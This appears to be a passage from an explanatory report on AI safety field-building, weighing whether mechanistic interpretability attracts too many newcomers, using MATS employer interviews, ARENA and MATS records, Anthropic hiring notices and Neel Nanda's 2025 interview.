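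In *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*, Luca Baroni and Mo Baker (2025) describe a more recent project unrelated to interpretability. They used reinforcement learning to try to make a small model solve maths problems while writing out reasoning that would lead other models to the wrong answer, but didn't succeed in the five days they had. So participants can choose other subjects, though ARENA has sometimes nudged them towards interpretability. In its 2024 call for applicants, ARENA's example of a possible capstone was applying a method from the interpretability week to new circuits.

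### The career explanation

Interpretability may also be popular because it is good for people's careers. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), the pseudonymous writer plex compares the area to the American space programme, which at its peak took 4.4% of the federal budget. Plex found that spending easier to understand after a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, plex argues, AI companies may favour interpretability because understanding a model's internals could help them build better products. Plex also says that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs, and that pay and prestige are a poor guide to whether someone is reducing the risk from AI.

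A commenter on the post made a more specific claim, arguing that mechanistic interpretability is better preparation for becoming an ordinary machine learning engineer than any other alignment research. The commenter was confident that a significant fraction of young researchers choose it partly for that reason, and thought companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic liked to sponsor interpretability internships and MATS streams because they knew how to judge the work and might later hire the people for commercial projects.

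One commenter disagreed with plex about the companies, doubting that Google DeepMind supported Nanda's stream to recruit for commercial work. The commenter found it plausible that individuals chose interpretability to build skills for better-paid jobs, but pointed out that this is a different argument from plex's because it concerns what newcomers want, not what companies pay for. Another asked whether the cause might run the other way, with people who already like machine learning engineering being drawn to the most engineering-heavy kind of safety research.

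Commenters offered a rival explanation, that interpretability is easier to get into. One said that it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, whereas much of the research that might do more to make advanced AI safe is "utterly soul grinding". Another had talked to a fair number of people joining the field to do interpretability, and said they found it easier to understand and less strange than the alternatives. plex agreed that this was a large part of the explanation, and could easily be persuaded that it was the main cause.

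The programmes' own records give the career explanation only limited support. OpenAI and Anthropic recruiters contacted ARENA right after its second run to ask about promising participants, so the training has market value. One participant in that run later wrote that they might well take a job making AI more capable because funding for alignment work had dried up. But they would have preferred to work on alignment, and their marketable skills came from the whole course, including reinforcement learning. Seven of Nanda's former scholars do interpretability research at leading AI companies, so the area can lead to a good job, but this doesn't show that anyone used it to move into commercial work.

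The Summer 2026 applications don't suggest a special career advantage either. If interpretability were by far the best route to a well-paid job, it should have attracted more people than evaluations or control, but it attracted slightly fewer. Interpretability mentors also selected much more for maths and research skills than for software engineering. And companies now sponsor research well beyond interpretability, as the range of subjects in Anthropic's Autumn 2026 stream shows. This evidence is weak, because building and testing AI agents is also a marketable skill, and the career incentive may have been stronger in 2024. Still, the view that newcomers choose interpretability because it is easy to start and well taught is based on what course organisers and people in contact with newcomers have seen, while the view that they choose it for the money is mostly conjecture about their motives.

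## What employers say they need: the 2024 talent report and later interviews

A research area can attract many newcomers and still have too few if employers want to hire more. MATS interviewed employers about their hiring needs in early 2024 and again in late 2025. Both times, employers mainly wanted people who were good at running experiments, and many were short of people to manage or supervise them. But neither set of findings compares research areas, so they can't show whether too many newcomers choose interpretability. Neel Nanda addressed this more directly in July 2025, when he said that interpretability attracts more than its share of people but still needs good ones.

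### The 2024 interviews

In winter and spring 2024, MATS staff held 31 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., May 2024) reports the findings. The team had set out to check a common claim that AI safety's greatest shortage is of research leaders. They found that this applied mainly to medium-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than new research ideas.

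The interviews were anonymous. The authors present a "distilled consensus" of what they considered valuable and responsible to share, without attributing views or giving counts. When they write that most organisations wanted a certain kind of person, a reader can't tell whether "most" means 60% or 95%, or how many interviewees worked for the same company.

The findings also cover only part of the field. The authors left out governance organisations because they weren't confident they had enough data. They focused mainly on the current job and funding market, which they thought had few openings for theoretical work unconnected to today's AI systems.

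### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The authors sorted people by their strengths rather than their research topics. Iterators are strong experimenters who make progress by testing ideas and learning quickly from the results. The main example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects. The other examples are Nanda, Dan Hendrycks and Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team.

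Iterators are the easiest kind to recognise, because nearly all of them have already done well elsewhere, often as engineers. If two applicants get the same score on a coding test, yams and colleagues would pick the one who finished sooner. Iterators improve by running a lot of experiments while keeping up with the field's debates. Someone from outside AI safety may need six months or more of extra training, but even a beginner can be useful to a team with many experiments to run.

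Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiment and originate research agendas. They tend to contribute little until they gain experience, but can then change the direction of the whole field. They develop by reading widely and arguing with other researchers, which takes a long time and depends on busy experts. A few interviewees thought a test of general intelligence or coding could identify Connectors, but more thought it requires several experts to talk with the person, usually over weeks.

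Amplifiers know enough to do research, but their main strength is managing, communicating and organising. MATS counts itself among the organisations staffed mostly by amplifiers. Management experience is a good sign that someone is an amplifier, and amplifiers learn mainly on the job, often in other industries. For learning about AI safety itself, the 2024 talent report suggests an introductory course or, more ambitiously, ARENA. Some of the people who spend a week on interpretability at ARENA may therefore be preparing to manage researchers.

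### What each kind of employer wanted

| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. They also set a very high standard for software engineering, because almost all their work involves huge amounts of their own code.

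Most small organisations exist to pursue one Connector's idea, so they rarely want a second Connector. Their founders can usually manage a handful of people, but need help once they have about 20 staff. Several growing organisations had noticed that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. Their leaders could provide the vision, so these organisations looked for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety.

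The ranking for independent research comes from funders. They thought there were plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established research directions and fewer on speculative new ones. The authors inferred that these funders would prefer independent researchers to work as Iterators.

Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Universities study many approaches to AI besides transformers, so academics value research that links transformers to older ideas in the field.

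The authors suggest that there may be too many aspiring Connectors. Many were applying to MATS and similar programmes, while few employers wanted to hire any.

MATS drew three conclusions for its own selection and training. It would favour Iterators, who are comparatively easy to identify, train and place, and can often do a Connector's job once they have enough experience. It would avoid selection methods that screen out Amplifiers. It would treat its time with Connectors more as a residency than a bootcamp, giving them regular contact with other researchers and putting less weight on their short-term results.

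### What the ranking means for interpretability

An Iterator can work on interpretability, evaluations or control. A company that tells MATS it wants ten Iterators might put all ten on interpretability or none of them, so high demand for Iterators does not show whether interpretability has too many of them or too few. Two of the four Iterators the authors name, Nanda and Olah, are interpretability researchers, which suggests that the area suits this kind of person but not that it needs more of them. MATS was reducing interpretability's share of its places at about the same time, and these findings neither support nor count against that decision.

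Anthropic's interpretability team provides a better guide to jobs in the area. In April 2024, Olah and four colleagues estimated in *Circuits Updates* that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on their own team. The team had hired 10 people in 2023 and planned to keep growing substantially.

MATS had about 28 interpretability scholars that winter, so they were more than half as numerous as the area's full-time workforce. The comparison is rough, because some of the 28 did other kinds of interpretability and not all of them would have been looking for a job. But unless the number of posts grew quickly, many of these scholars would have struggled to find one. The area did grow, and by July 2025 Nanda put it at a couple of hundred people, though that figure may include students and others without full-time posts.

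### Three objections

Readers raised several objections in the comments on the 2024 findings. One pointed out that each extra person adds less to the same line of research. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably found most of the easy results, especially if the people joining them are also Iterators. The commenter thought adding more people could still make sense if advanced AI is coming soon and the field needs usable results fast.

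One of the authors agreed that returns diminish but thought the field was far from running out of easy work. Many interviewees had asked for a mix of roughly 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The author thought each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. Partly for this reason, the author would raise the commenter's figure of 100 by a few orders of magnitude.

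Even two orders of magnitude would mean 10,000 people in interpretability, when the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. The figure can only be a guess about how many experiments are worth doing, not an estimate of how many people employers would hire. The condition about managers also matters because an organisation with a long list of experiments and nobody to supervise them won't hire 100 people. The author likewise said that in mechanistic interpretability, five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector working together would achieve more than 30 Iterators. If that's right, the area could have more beginners than it can use and still have far more work than people to do it.

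Another commenter said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. An organisation that already has a founder with a research agenda is unlikely to want another, but new organisations need founders too. An author replied that they had deliberately said little about founders, because the number needed depends on strategy for the field as a whole.

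New employers can also change the demand for researchers in an area. By July 2025, for example, the start-up Goodfire had raised $50 million to build products using mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda thought it was hiring a lot of people.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team raised the third objection, disagreeing that large AI companies always need Iterators most. At the time, the team considered managers its most important hire and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. The commenter also thought the findings undervalued research engineers, without whom the team could not have produced *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its study of the features inside one of Anthropic's commercial models.

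An author replied that this didn't conflict with the findings, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A team can therefore need a manager most urgently and still need more Iterators in total. For every new safety team, the author would want to train one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators. The author also considered research engineers largely Iterators, and guessed that MATS scholars working on evaluations, oversight or control could become good ones.

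If so, a vacancy on an interpretability team doesn't necessarily require training in interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability researchers supported this in an undated recruiting message, which said that most of them had previously worked in other fields, such as physics, neuroscience and software engineering, and encouraged people with no interpretability experience to apply.

Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), a notice posted in April, says that the interpretability team has no openings for research managers but is "actively growing" its numbers of research engineers and research scientists. The shortage of managers seems to have eased at this one employer, while demand for researchers has continued.

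### What had changed by late 2025

MATS ran another round of interviews in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman of MATS Research held all 23, speaking with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government organisations. The result is again a summary of impressions without counts. It covers governance as well as technical work, though from fewer interviews.

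Employers still preferred Iterators, but now wanted much more experience. Technical organisations were short of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend hired mostly people who needed little supervision. In choosing candidates, they relied most on having worked with the person or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, which makes programmes like MATS an important route to a job.

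AI added to this pressure. Interviewees found that senior engineers used AI coding tools far more effectively than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more everyday experiments. In 2024, few organisations had wanted Connectors, and interviewees' predictions about future needs had shown no consistent pattern.

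Demand for Amplifiers was growing too, and their work had broadened. In 2024, employers mostly wanted them to manage people and projects inside growing organisations. By late 2025, the role also included running projects across several organisations and applying technical findings to policy. Around the same time, Ryan Kidd told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that finding and training Amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of building the field.

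Teichman's summary doesn't mention interpretability. The only technical research area it names is the evaluation of language models, as an example of expertise that can help an outsider get a safety research job at a leading AI company. This passing example gives little evidence of whether evaluations need more people than interpretability.

The findings could still matter for interpretability indirectly. The field appeals to beginners partly because they can start running small experiments almost at once, and employers expect AI to take over this kind of work. But much of the work in evaluations and control is also experimental, so it isn't clear that interpretability would lose more junior jobs than those fields would.

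### Nanda's view of his own area

In a July 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, asked Nanda what he would tell someone deciding between mechanistic interpretability and something else. Nanda said that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect the area to be "disproportionately oversubscribed, because it's a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technically minded people find hard to resist. The summary published with the interview goes slightly further and calls the area "probably too popular relative to other alignment research".

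Like ARENA's organisers, Nanda pointed to interpretability's good teaching materials and modest need for computing power. These reasons explain why people choose it, but they don't prove that too many do. His stronger point was his worry that few people seemed excited about trying to make AI safe in the first place, through work such as scalable oversight or making models harder to attack.

Nanda leads an interpretability team and was about to recruit for his MATS stream, so he had little to gain from calling the area oversubscribed. That makes his opinion more credible, though he gave no figures. His view also fits MATS's Summer 2026 round, in which interpretability had the most applicants per stream.

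He also said in the interview that "the current fraction is too high", referring to the fraction of interpretability researchers who want to reverse-engineer models completely, not the share of all safety researchers who do interpretability.

Nanda had two main reasons for thinking interpretability still needs people. One was that AI safety as a whole is far too small, and he wanted many more AI researchers to work on every part of it, including interpretability. An area can have too large a share of a field and still have too few people. As an invented example, suppose interpretability has 200 of a field's 600 researchers but should ideally have 1,000 of 5,000. Its share should then fall from a third to a fifth while its workforce grows fivefold.

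His other reason was that people can't move between areas as easily as discussions of neglected areas tend to assume. Nanda thought he would be much less effective elsewhere, partly because he finds quick feedback so motivating. He also saw a big difference between the best junior interpretability researchers and decent ones, so sending a potentially excellent one to another area could be a loss. But he thought people with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area.

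Wiblin doubted that someone just starting out would be very well suited to interpretability but not to control or scalable oversight. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental data, but he thought some people could succeed in most areas, and control researchers had told him that they also value good experimenters. This makes personal fit a good reason for people who are already doing well in interpretability to stay, but a weaker reason for beginners who haven't tried anything else to choose it. Nanda advised beginners to try several areas. One of his former MATS scholars, Cody Rushing, now works full time on control at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

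How many people interpretability needs also depends on how much it can achieve. In its 2026 notice, Anthropic's interpretability team calls a mechanistic understanding of models "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". If that's right, there is a strong case for adding people even though the area is already popular.

Nanda once had similar hopes, but he no longer expects researchers to understand models well enough to guarantee that they aren't deceptive. He doubts that any other method could guarantee this either. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be enormously important, and now sees a high chance that it will be moderately important. He doesn't think this change justifies heavy cuts to investment in the area.

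He also pointed out that an area's growth is often limited by how fast teams can expand and how many people experienced researchers can mentor, rather than by a lack of applicants. He wanted good candidates to apply for interpretability and for other areas, and thought most people apply for too few things and are bad at judging where they fit. He would be sad, for example, to see someone who could do solid interpretability work apply only for control, just miss the standard and end up with nothing.
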